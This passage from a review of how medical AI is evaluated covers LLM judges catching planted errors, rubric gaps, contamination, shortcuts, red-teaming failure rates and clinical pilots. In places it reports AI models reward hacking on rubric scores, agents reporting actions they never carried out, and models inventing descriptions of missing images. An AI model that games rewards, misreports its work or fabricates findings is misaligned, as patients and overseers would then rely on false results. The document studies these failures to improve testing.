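Ghafouri's November 2026 study measures error detection directly. It uses MedAgentBench, the mock health record system in which AI agents look up results and place orders. Ghafouri collected 193 records of correctly completed tasks, 137 from two AI agents and 56 from scripts. Each record shows the lookups, the system's responses, the orders and the final answer. Ghafouri then made 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a missing laboratory check.

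Six open-weight LLM judges examined the correct and faulty records separately. The main measure, paired discrimination, is:

paired score = share of faulty records flagged − share of matching correct records flagged

A judge that flags every record catches all the errors but scores 0. A judge that flags every faulty record and no correct one scores 1. Ghafouri also varied how much of the record the judges received and how they were to examine it. The ranges below cover the different instructions:

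| What the judges received | Paired score, final answer unchanged by the error | Paired score, final answer changed | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 54–56% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 39–44% |
| Also the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.69 | 6–8% |

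When the judges saw only the final answer, they could not distinguish faulty records from correct ones. Under the simplest instruction, they flagged 56% of the correct records and 89% of the most dangerous errors. The 89% is not evidence that they detected those errors, because none of the errors changed the final answer. The judges received identical text for the faulty and correct versions of each record, so they would have flagged both equally often, apart from chance.

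When the judges had the full record and were told to examine each step, their average paired score across all errors was 0.75. The agent's actions and the system's responses each accounted for about half of the improvement. The responses added 0.39 to the score from the actions alone, because they let the judges compare the agent's claims with the actual data. They also cut false alarms from 39% to 7%. The agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18, possibly because the judges accepted the agent's explanation instead of checking the number.

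Ghafouri compared the judges with two programs that don't use a language model. One is MedAgentBench's built-in grader, which checks answers and orders against the benchmark's solutions. The other is a rule-based checker that Ghafouri wrote to examine each step against the patient's full record. The table shows the share of planted errors that each one caught:

| Planted error | Records | Built-in grader | Rule-based checker | Average judge |
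|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% |
| Order conflicts with laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% |
| Action reported but not carried out | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
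| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% |

The built-in grader caught 91% of the errors but passed all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check, because the order was still correct. An agent that orders potassium without checking the patient's level will sooner or later give it to someone whose level is already too high. Until then, a benchmark that grades only the result would record each of these orders as a success.

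The judges had the most trouble with misreported values. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine that the judge gave even though its explanation stated that the reported value contradicted the record.

Medical training did not help either. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size missed none. The five judges other than MedGemma each caught all 12 errors in the highest severity class when they had the full record. But with only 12 errors tested, a judge that caught them all could still miss up to 22% of similar errors, at the 95% confidence level.

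Combining different methods worked better than adding more judges. The best single judge had a paired score of 0.81, and a panel of all six reached only about 0.85 because the judges tended to miss the same errors. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the planted errors, and adding the rule-based checker raised this to 97%.

The 97% may be too optimistic for other settings. Ghafouri wrote the rules and also chose the kinds of error to plant. Correct records entered the study only if they passed the checker, so the study could not measure false alarms on them. The tasks were short, each faulty record had only one error, and fixed rules set its severity without clinician review. Skipped checks also occurred without being planted. In nine of 587 unmodified agent runs that the built-in grader had accepted, the checker found that the agent was right to place no order but had never looked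 up the result that justified this.

### Missing information

Ghafouri's judges could often spot a missing step in a short task, but omissions are harder to detect in a long conversation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested graders on the kind of notes AI scribes write after listening to a consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note left out a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it added or altered one.

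The grader read the transcript and a note, and the researchers measured how often it scored the flawed note below the good one. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight grader designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. New wording, voting and automatic prompt improvement did not make the graders useful for detecting omissions.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that the grader can check a false statement against the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to check. They therefore had the grader first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of good notes. Another caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. This is progress, but even the second version missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions.

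Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM, so this weakness could affect the cases that matter most. Grading is easier in NOHARM itself because experts have already listed the actions that a good answer should include. A rubric criterion such as "advises emergency care" helps in the same way. The problem remains for anything the rubric leaves out.

### Mistakes that the rubric does not cover

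In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a rubric has no criterion for a mistake. They took OpenAI's o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert errors of 13 types, one at a time, without using the rubric. The benchmark's usual grader then scored the original and flawed answers against the same criteria.

The original and flawed answers most often tied. The researchers counted each comparison as 1 when the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when the flawed answer scored higher, so an average of 0.5 means that the scores do not separate the two. The average was 0.599 on HealthBench and little better than chance on HealthBench Professional. HealthBench Professional had about two criteria per question on average in this sample, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so a planted error is less likely to affect one of them.

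Many of the errors were serious. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no visible difference to the score. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. They unanimously judged that wrong doses and cut-off values would do so, but these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well.

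A stronger grader would not solve this. When Farrow and colleagues regraded HealthBench answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common result. Even a grader that follows its instructions perfectly will not penalize a wrong dose if no criterion covers dosing.

The researchers also checked each claim in an answer against search results. Among 380 pairs with tied scores, this method flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been real mistakes, since nobody had verified that the originals were error-free. This check can help a physician decide where to look, but its flags are too unreliable to count as errors without review.

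### When the grader also trains the model

The errors a grader misses do more harm if developers use its marks to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader overlooks wrong doses, its marks won't discourage the model from giving them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a small language model on rubric marks for medical questions made its answers more complete, but factual correctness, relevance and safety got worse in every run. Better graders reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Part of the reason may be that most criteria, including about 76% of those in HealthBench, reward content for being present. This favors answers that cover everything, even if some of the content is wrong.

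If the developer then tests the model with the same kind of grader and rubric, the score can rise while the answers become less safe. This is a practical concern, since developers trained Doctor-R1, a clinical agent that Ghafouri mentions, on an LLM judge's marks, including marks for safety. A buyer should ask whether the developer trained the model with the benchmark's grader, its rubrics or similar ones.

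Problems can also arise without such training, when the grader and the tested model come from the same family. Models trained on similar data may share an error, which the grader will then mark as correct. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies, 36 of which used graders from OpenAI's GPT family. Independent physicians can catch shared errors if they know the right answer and check enough cases, so the review's claim that standard agreement measures can't reveal them seems too strong. But 13 of the 49 studies used no human experts, and the 36 that did used a median of three.

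Evidence of simple favoritism is weaker. Ghafouri found no sign that judges favored agents from their own model family after accounting for the type of error. Pakull and colleagues found a general preference for AI-written text, but the model that had written the text did not show the strongest preference for it. Using a grader from a different developer is still an easy precaution, though that grader may get some of the same facts wrong.

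### How many warnings are true

Even a good grader can produce mostly false warnings if errors are rare. In Ghafouri's study, Gemma 3 27B had a sensitivity of 85%, meaning that it flagged 85% of faulty records. It flagged 3% of correct records, which is a specificity of 97%. Applied to 10,000 records, those rates give:

| | Errors in 1% of records | Errors in 5% of records |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty records | 100 | 500 |
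| Faulty records flagged | 85 | 425 |
| Correct records flagged | 297 | 285 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 22% | 60% |
| Faulty records missed | 15 | 75 |

Ghafouri gives slightly higher shares for the strongest judge, 25% and 63%, which fit a false-alarm rate of about 2.6% before rounding. Either way, about three in four warnings are false at a 1% error rate. This is acceptable if a physician reviews each warning, since 382 records are far fewer than 10,000, but not if someone reports all 382 warnings as errors.

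### Correcting an observed error rate

A developer who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct for its mistakes. The share of records that a grader flags has two parts, the faulty records it catches and the correct ones it flags by mistake:

flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the formula that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends and traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

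true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 4% of answers as errors, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, the estimated true error rate is (0.04 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.01 / 0.82. This is about 1.2%, less than a third of the uncorrected 4%. In 10,000 answers, there would be about 122 errors, and the grader would flag about 104 of them. The other 296 of its 400 flags would be false alarms.

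The correction can also raise the estimated error rate. If the errors are omissions and the grader performs like the first of Fox and colleagues' two methods, its sensitivity is 24.6% and its specificity 97.3%. With the same 4% of answers flagged, the true rate would be about 5.9%. A developer therefore has to measure sensitivity separately for each important type of error, on material like that in the test.

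The estimate is also unreliable when errors are rare. Based on Ghafouri's 193 correct records, the false-alarm rate is between about 1% and 6%. If it is 1%, then the 4% of answers flagged imply a true error rate of 3.6%. If it is 4% or more, all the flags could be false alarms, and the estimate falls to zero. About 1,100 correct records would narrow the false-alarm rate to between 2% and 4%, but the true error rate could still be anywhere from zero to 2.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction also becomes unstable when a grader is poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

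A very low flag rate is not reassuring if the grader misses most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that handle customer transactions, whose grader caught only about a fifth of known problems. If a grader catches 20% of errors and raises no false alarms, a flag rate of 1% means 5% of the answers contain an error.

### How to validate a grader

Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose a framework called MedJUDGE for deciding how much checking a grader needs. It covers validity, safety and accountability, and uses three tiers of clinical risk, so a grader whose mistakes could harm patients faces stricter requirements than one that checks routine paperwork. The framework is conceptual, and its main value is in making developers consider the consequences of a grading error before they choose a test. None of the 49 studies in the review tested whether graders judge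 severity correctly or whether their marks stay stable over time.

For a grader that will support a claim about patient safety, the 2026 studies suggest this procedure:

1. **Set the rules first.** Choose the sample, the analysis and the pass marks before anyone sees a grade. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) does this for its planned comparison with physicians. Choose a grader from a different developer than the system under test, and give it the full record.
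2. **Define severity in writing.** When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of clinical details without a written scale, the kappa between them was only 0.18. With one, two other models reached 0.66. Clinicians should write the scale or at least approve it.
3. **Plant errors at each level of severity.** Include wrong doses, omissions, misreported values, skipped checks and mistakes that the rubric does not cover. Keep the correct version of each answer, and add harmless edits to see whether the grader reacts to any change at all. Use at least 60 severe errors of each important type. A grader that catches all 60 probably misses fewer than 5% of similar ones.
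4. **Report each result separately.** Give the detection rate for every type and severity of error, alongside the share of correct answers flagged. A single agreement figure is not enough.
5. **Compare the grader with blinded physicians on real answers.** Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians marked 159 items without seeing the grader's marks or one another's. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth settled disagreements. A safety test should add extra high-risk cases to such a sample, because a random one may contain very few.
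6. **Use rule-based checks wherever code can do the job.** A program can confirm that an order is for the right patient, that the dose and unit are within limits, that the required laboratory check came first and that a reported value matches the record. Test these rules for false alarms on records that they did not help to select.
7. **Repeat the validation after any change** to the grader, its prompt or the type of answer it marks.
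8. **Have a physician review every potentially severe case,** including those that the grader passed. The reviewers should select these cases by their content, such as chest pain or a high-risk drug, as well as by the grader's warnings. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 answers concern emergencies and the grader flags another 380. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 150 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for all 10,000.

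## Checking whether the result holds when the cases change

Even with a realistic simulated patient, a sound scoring rule and an accurate grader, a benchmark measures how a system did on only one set of cases. Real patients will have other cases and describe them in other words, and the product they use may differ from the model researchers tested. In recent tests, memorized cases seem to have raised most scores by only a few points. Missing information changed scores more, lowering one leading model's by more than 20 points. The most alarming figure, that 94% of correct answers failed under pressure, comes from a deliberate search for failures, so it doesn't estimate how often they happen in ordinary use.

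### Test cases seen in training

The internet text used to train language models includes many exam questions and published case reports. A model trained on a test case may recall the answer instead of working it out, a problem known as contamination. Outsiders rarely know what is in the training data, so they have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave models only the answer choices from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The two best models did this for about a quarter of 2,576 questions. Across 12 models, accuracy averaged 7.4 points higher on the questions a model could reconstruct. If memorization caused that whole difference and affected only those questions, it would add about 1.9 points (0.25 × 7.4) to a top model's score. The real effect could be smaller, because easy questions are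 probably also easier to reconstruct, or larger, because a model may have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

Researchers can also compare cases published before and after a model's training data ends. In *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 45.0% on older case reports and nearly 10 points lower on newer ones. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on the newer cases than on the full set, but the largest drop was about 4 points. These drops can't be attributed to memorization of older cases alone, because newer cases may require medical knowledge that did not exist when the model was trained.

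Some tests found no sign of contamination. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports equivalent accuracy on published and newly written questions, although near-perfect scores would have made a difference hard to detect. The AI systems also generally did better on SDBench's newest cases, which is further evidence against contamination. Contamination is therefore a good reason to distrust a lead of two or three points, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of 40.

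### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also do well on cases it has never seen by using a shortcut, a feature of the test that gives away the answer but won't be there in the clinic. To look for shortcuts, a tester can remove information that the task should require. If the score barely falls, the model was not relying on that information.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks of image or video understanding, three of them medical or biological. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On one medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% of questions correctly with the images and 44% without them, while random guessing would have scored 20%. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. It beat the leading AI models and the radiologists on new questions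 from the same benchmark.

Asadi and colleagues then dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of each of three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of them. GPT-5.1's score on microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The lower score understates the model's ability, because the filter also removes questions that a model guessed correctly and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The change in ranking matters more than the drop in score to a buyer choosing between models.

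This failure could also harm patients directly, because a patient whose photograph fails to upload could still receive a frightening diagnosis. When asked about images that nobody had supplied, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from missing images often included heart attacks and melanoma.

Models can also use the answer choices as a shortcut. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld them, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models with special medical training lost the most. Part of the drop may occur because some questions have several defensible answers without the list. But patients don't come with four possible diagnoses to choose from, so the test without choices is closer to the task in a clinic.

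### Wording and the patient's identity

In the Oxford study, two people with similar headaches received opposite advice from the same chatbot. To find out how much wording matters, testers write two versions of a case that differ in one respect and compare the answers.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether results held when the cases changed, with five older models and ten physicians. The questions were whether a patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but its score fell 10.1 points when the patient used more emotional or colloquial language.

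Some rewordings might have changed the medical meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. The models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points, while physicians gained 0.8. Selecting cases this way partly explains the physicians' stability, so the models' losses are better evidence than the contrast with physicians. MedGemma, the least accurate model on the original cases, was also the most stable, so a high score doesn't guarantee consistent advice.

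A patient's stated identity can change the advice too. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts. The models more often directed patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested more transfers for uninsured patients and less pain medication for women.

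These effects vary between systems and tasks, and the patient's race had little effect in the ChatGPT Health triage test. A buyer therefore can't tell which biases, if any, a product has without testing it.

### Missing data and repeated runs

Unlike a tidy test case, a real health record may lack the information needed to answer a question. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,008 pairs of questions about hospital records. One question in each pair could be answered from the records. The other differed only in one condition, which the records did not support, and the agent had to recognize this and show why.

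For example, one question asked for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0. A wrong response cited a 9:00 dose, although the potassium result came at 10:00 and the patient received no insulin after that. A doctor who relied on the response would think someone had already treated the dangerous potassium level.

GPT-5.4 got 78.3% of the answerable questions right but only 55.8% of the unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same on answerable questions, at 83.4% and 82.4%, but they scored 58.4% and 37.1% on unanswerable ones. A hospital that compared only their scores on answerable questions would miss the 21-point difference on unanswerable ones. Refusing more often does not solve the problem, because GPT-4.1 declined to answer 80.6% of the unanswerable questions but gave adequate evidence for only about a third of those refusals.

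The researchers also ran each task four times. GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 82.4% of them but all four times on only 44.5%, so on about 38% it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Scoring the best of several attempts would give 82.4%, but a clinician usually makes one attempt and has no way to tell whether it succeeded.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with dynamic red-teaming, in which software attacks a model and adapts to its replies. It used 100 MedQA exam questions per model, all of which that model had already answered correctly. The median failure rate was 94%, and the lowest was 69%, for OpenAI's o4-mini.

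The attacking software could change a question in six ways, alone or in combination. It saw the model's earlier answers and had up to five rounds, stopping at the first failure. Repeated attempts push the figure up. If a model failed 43% of altered questions and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one failure in five would be:

1 − (1 − 0.43)⁵ = 0.94

Most of the models failed within three rounds, so many of them probably had a failure rate per attempt above 43%. Even so, 94% is the share of questions for which the software found at least one change that led to a wrong answer, not the share of altered questions that the models got wrong.

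Three of the six changes alter which answer is correct, so the 94% figure is not simply the share of answers that the models flipped. In one question, the software changed a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, from 4.2 to 420 and added an answer option for impossible information in the text. A model that kept its original, medically correct diagnosis would count as failing. Missing such a typing error could be dangerous in practice, but it is a different fault from abandoning a correct diagnosis.

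A second experiment is more relevant to patients. The researchers used 192 HealthBench conversations and the six models that did best on them. The software chose a criterion that the model's reply had met, then made one targeted change to the user's message, such as adding an irrelevant story or a misleading suggestion. On average, the new reply failed the criterion in 76% of cases. Physicians checked samples of the altered messages and judged 92% to 97% of them valid. This is strong evidence that the models were easy to mislead, although the software still chose changes that were likely to work.

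The same caution applies to the paper's results on bias. Changing the patient's stated identity altered the advice in 24% of 415 scenarios, but the software chose the identity label it rated most likely to change it. The effect would probably be smaller for an average patient from one of these groups.

### Are such changes too rare to matter?

Developers can reasonably object that patients don't search for the wording most likely to make a chatbot fail. Pan and colleagues rate the most effective change to the exam questions, asking which answer was *not* correct, as clinically implausible. But they rate misleading suggestions and impossible values as highly plausible, since patients arrive with wrong ideas about their illness and staff make typing errors.

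To estimate the effect on ordinary use, a tester has to weight each failure rate by how common that kind of case is:

contribution to overall failures = share of real cases × failure rate on those cases

Suppose, hypothetically, that a system mishandles 70% of messages with an impossible laboratory value, and one message in 500 contains one. These failures affect 0.14% of all messages. If the system mishandles only 10% of messages with a wrong self-diagnosis, but one message in five contains one, the failures affect 2% of all messages. A hospital could estimate how often each problem occurs from its own messages. A rare problem still deserves a separate limit on failures if it could lead to a fatal mistake.

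### The tested model and the product

Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets software send it requests directly. Patients use an app, which may add hidden instructions, web search or memory of earlier chats, or run a different model version. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that accuracy was 3.4 points higher through APIs than through the matching chatbots. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

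The app sometimes does better than the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking, GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the overall gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which compared health answers from the API, ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, also found that some differences reversed when the underlying model changed. A buyer therefore can't correct an API score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and has to test the product itself.

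Published results also tend to describe old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that the average time from a model's release to a study's publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Randomized trials tested models with a median age of 21 months, and half of the trials did not specify the version. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) reports that 68.7% of the 2026 evaluations it examined used models at least a year old.

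The objection that a bad result is out of date is therefore often fair. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, the best models, including o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 50%, while physicians scored 66%. Developers have long since replaced both of those models. All the models in the 94% study also date from 2025 or earlier.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations in four countries and found that the share of high-risk answers rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have asked different questions as the models changed, so the upgrades may not have caused the rise. Even so, the finding shows that an old safety concern can persist after an upgrade.

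Re-running a test on the current model would settle much of this. If the model does better on both the original and the altered cases but the gap between them stays the same, it has become more accurate but no more stable. If the gap closes, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or the model may have trained on the published test. New alterations can help to separate these explanations, and Pan and colleagues' software generates new ones on each run for about $8 to $12 per 100 exam questions. A re-run would not show how often real patients trigger the remaining failures.

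### How to test whether a result holds

1. Write fresh cases from recent local records, after removing identifying details. Include common complaints, emergencies and incomplete records. Keep the cases offline and away from the vendor until the test.
2. Test the product that patients or staff will use, with its normal instructions and tools. Record the version, settings and time of every run, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did, because providers update hosted models without notice.
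3. Run each unaltered case at least five times. Report how often the advice was safe every time, as well as the average. These runs also show how much the advice varies when nothing in the case has changed.
4. Write paired versions that change one thing, such as tone, an irrelevant detail or a wrong self-diagnosis. In others, remove a necessary fact or image and check that the system asks for it.
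5. Count changes in both directions. Suppose that, in 200 pairs, 20 answers go from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 7 points, but 13% of the answers changed between right and wrong. If the rewording had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.
6. Change the patient's stated race, sex, income or insurance in the same way. Clinicians should decide beforehand which details ought to affect the advice, since sex can matter medically and insurance can limit the options. Then compare results for real patients where possible. Detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 15% between two separate groups takes about 680 patients in each.
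7. Set limits for dangerous errors before the test, and agree with the vendor on which changes require a retest.

A workable rule is to retest after any change that could alter the advice a user receives. The extent of the retest can depend on the change:

| Change to the product | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New underlying model or version, including an automatic update | All cases, pairs, subgroups and repeated runs |
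| New hidden instructions or safety filters | All emergencies and paired versions, plus a sample of ordinary cases |
| New search source, tool or link to health records | Every case that uses it, including missing and contradictory data |
| New language, patient group or clinical use | Fresh cases for that use, with subgroup comparisons |
| New screen layout with the same model and instructions | A short set of emergencies, entered through the new screen |

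The vendor should have to announce these changes in advance. Since some updates arrive without warning, the hospital should also run a small fixed set of cases every week and repeat the full test if the answers change. Changes in patients or medical practice can also make an old result unreliable, even if the product stays the same.

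## Testing in clinics, from silent running to randomized trials

A system can pass all the checks described above before any patient has used it. Only studies in real care can show whether it leaves patients better off. The fullest example so far is the testing of AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes for mistakes at a chain of Kenyan clinics. Clinicians with access to it made 13% to 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. A randomized trial with more than 9,000 patients then found no significant change in how often treatment failed.

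### Five stages of testing

Testing should start where mistakes can't reach a patient and move step by step towards ordinary care.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | What must be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on real records | Whether the system copes with real cases and untidy notes | Whether it can get the facts from a patient | Severe errors stay below a limit set in advance, on local records |
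| User tests | Whether the intended users understand the output and act on it correctly | How people behave when they are ill or busy | Users do at least as well as with their usual resources |
| Silent running | Speed, breakdowns and false alarms on live cases | Whether clinicians will follow the advice | The system is stable, and reviewers find its hidden output safe |
| Supervised pilot | Whether real use is workable, and whether it causes common or obvious harm | Rare harms, or whether patients do better than without it | Every serious event has an explanation and a fix |
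| Randomized trial | Whether the system changes outcomes compared with other care | Very rare harms, or results elsewhere and with later versions | For wider use, benefits outweigh harms and monitoring is ready |

Few products go through the stages in exactly this order, and a tool that only drafts letters may not need all of them. The law also sets requirements. But if a developer skips a stage, patients may be the first to encounter a fault that a safer test would have caught.

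### Tests on real records

The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* includes a test of this kind among its comparisons, which Brodeur and colleagues published in Science in 2026. OpenAI's o1 and physicians gave second opinions at triage on 76 real emergency cases. The model scored 67.1% and the physicians scored 55.3%.

If the model and the physicians had worked on separate groups of patients, the 95% confidence interval for the 11.8-point difference would be about −4 to 27 points. The true interval is probably narrower because both worked on the same cases. Even so, 76 cases are too few to establish how large the model's advantage is.

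Real records are harder than vignettes because nobody has edited them for a test. But a clinician has already questioned the patient and chosen what to write down. A record also contains only the tests the doctors ordered, so if the system selects a different one, nobody knows what the result would have been.

Diagnostic accuracy on records can also hide gaps in other clinical work. In Ferber and colleagues' test on past emergency cases, the AI diagnosed most patients correctly but requested only 53.5% of the relevant procedures. This is a reason to check procedure requests as well as diagnoses. It doesn't count against the AI, since the physicians requested even fewer, 38.3%.

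A hospital can run this stage on its own records at no risk to patients. It should use consecutive cases, because hand-picked ones tend to be unusual or well documented. It should also include patients who were sent home and later came back. If 300 consecutive records produced no severe errors, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the severe error rate at 1%.

### User tests

The Oxford study tested chatbots with members of the public and found performance losses that did not appear in the chatbots' scores when tested alone. Tools for clinicians also need testing with their intended users. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, tested AI Consult with its staff.

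AI Consult is part of Penda's electronic record system. When a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes and returns a color. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice the clinician can choose to read, and red opens a warning the clinician has to acknowledge. The clinician makes all the decisions.

The tests revealed three problems that had little to do with medical knowledge and that a benchmark of the model's advice would have missed. Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. An early version showed nothing when the notes were fine, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. In another version, acknowledging one red warning could trigger a new check on notes the clinician was still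 typing, which led to a series of pointless warnings.

User tests don't catch every problem. After the launch, Penda's staff found that many clinicians were getting advice too late because simultaneous requests had slowed the system. Engineers had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

### Silent running

Silent running can find this kind of fault before it affects care. The system processes live cases at full volume, but clinicians don't see its output. The hospital can measure response times, look for missing data and count how many warnings clinicians would have received. Even a low rate of needless warnings can cause many interruptions. Penda's system makes more than 8,000 checks a day, so if 1% of them produced a needless red warning, clinicians would be interrupted more than 80 times a day.

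Penda called its version "shadow mode" and used it mainly for comparison. When it introduced AI Consult to half of its clinicians in 2025, the tool ran silently for the other half. In the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings left only slightly fewer serious ones unresolved than those who couldn't. Penda reviewed the warnings and found them generally good, so the problem was that clinicians weren't acting on them. It responded with coaching, support from respected colleagues and individual feedback, and the share of visits that ended with an unresolved serious warning fell substantially.

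Before starting a silent run, a hospital has to decide what to do if the hidden output points to a danger that the clinician has missed. A physician outside the care team could review the most serious warnings each day and contact the clinic when a patient may be at risk. This protects patients, although researchers can no longer learn from those cases what would have happened without the system.

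A chatbot that interviews patients can't run silently, because it needs someone to answer its questions. Its developer can test it on transcripts of nurses' calls, but someone has to supervise its first real conversations.

### A supervised pilot with stopping rules

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) outscored physicians in several of the studies with patient actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient.

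A physician watched each chat live by video call, with instructions to stop it in any of four situations:

1. Someone was at immediate risk of harm.
2. The chat was causing the patient serious distress.
3. The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
4. The patient asked to stop.

After the chat, the physician corrected any errors with the patient. The researchers also paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data.

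The supervisors did not stop any of the chats. They made three remarks to patients: one to rule out an emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one to correct an error in which AMIE described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a higher count, with supervisors correcting or adding to as many as six chats.

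With no stops in 100 chats, the upper bound on the true rate is 3%. The researchers switched to a faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, after 50 chats, so the bound for each version alone is about 6%. These bounds apply only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded anyone who was pregnant, had a mental health complaint or lacked a suitable computer. Participants also tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. The pilot is therefore weak evidence on whether AMIE would recognize an emergency.

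AMIE's diagnostic results also need careful interpretation. AMIE didn't examine any patients, but its list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician, and its first choice was right for 55 (56%). Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

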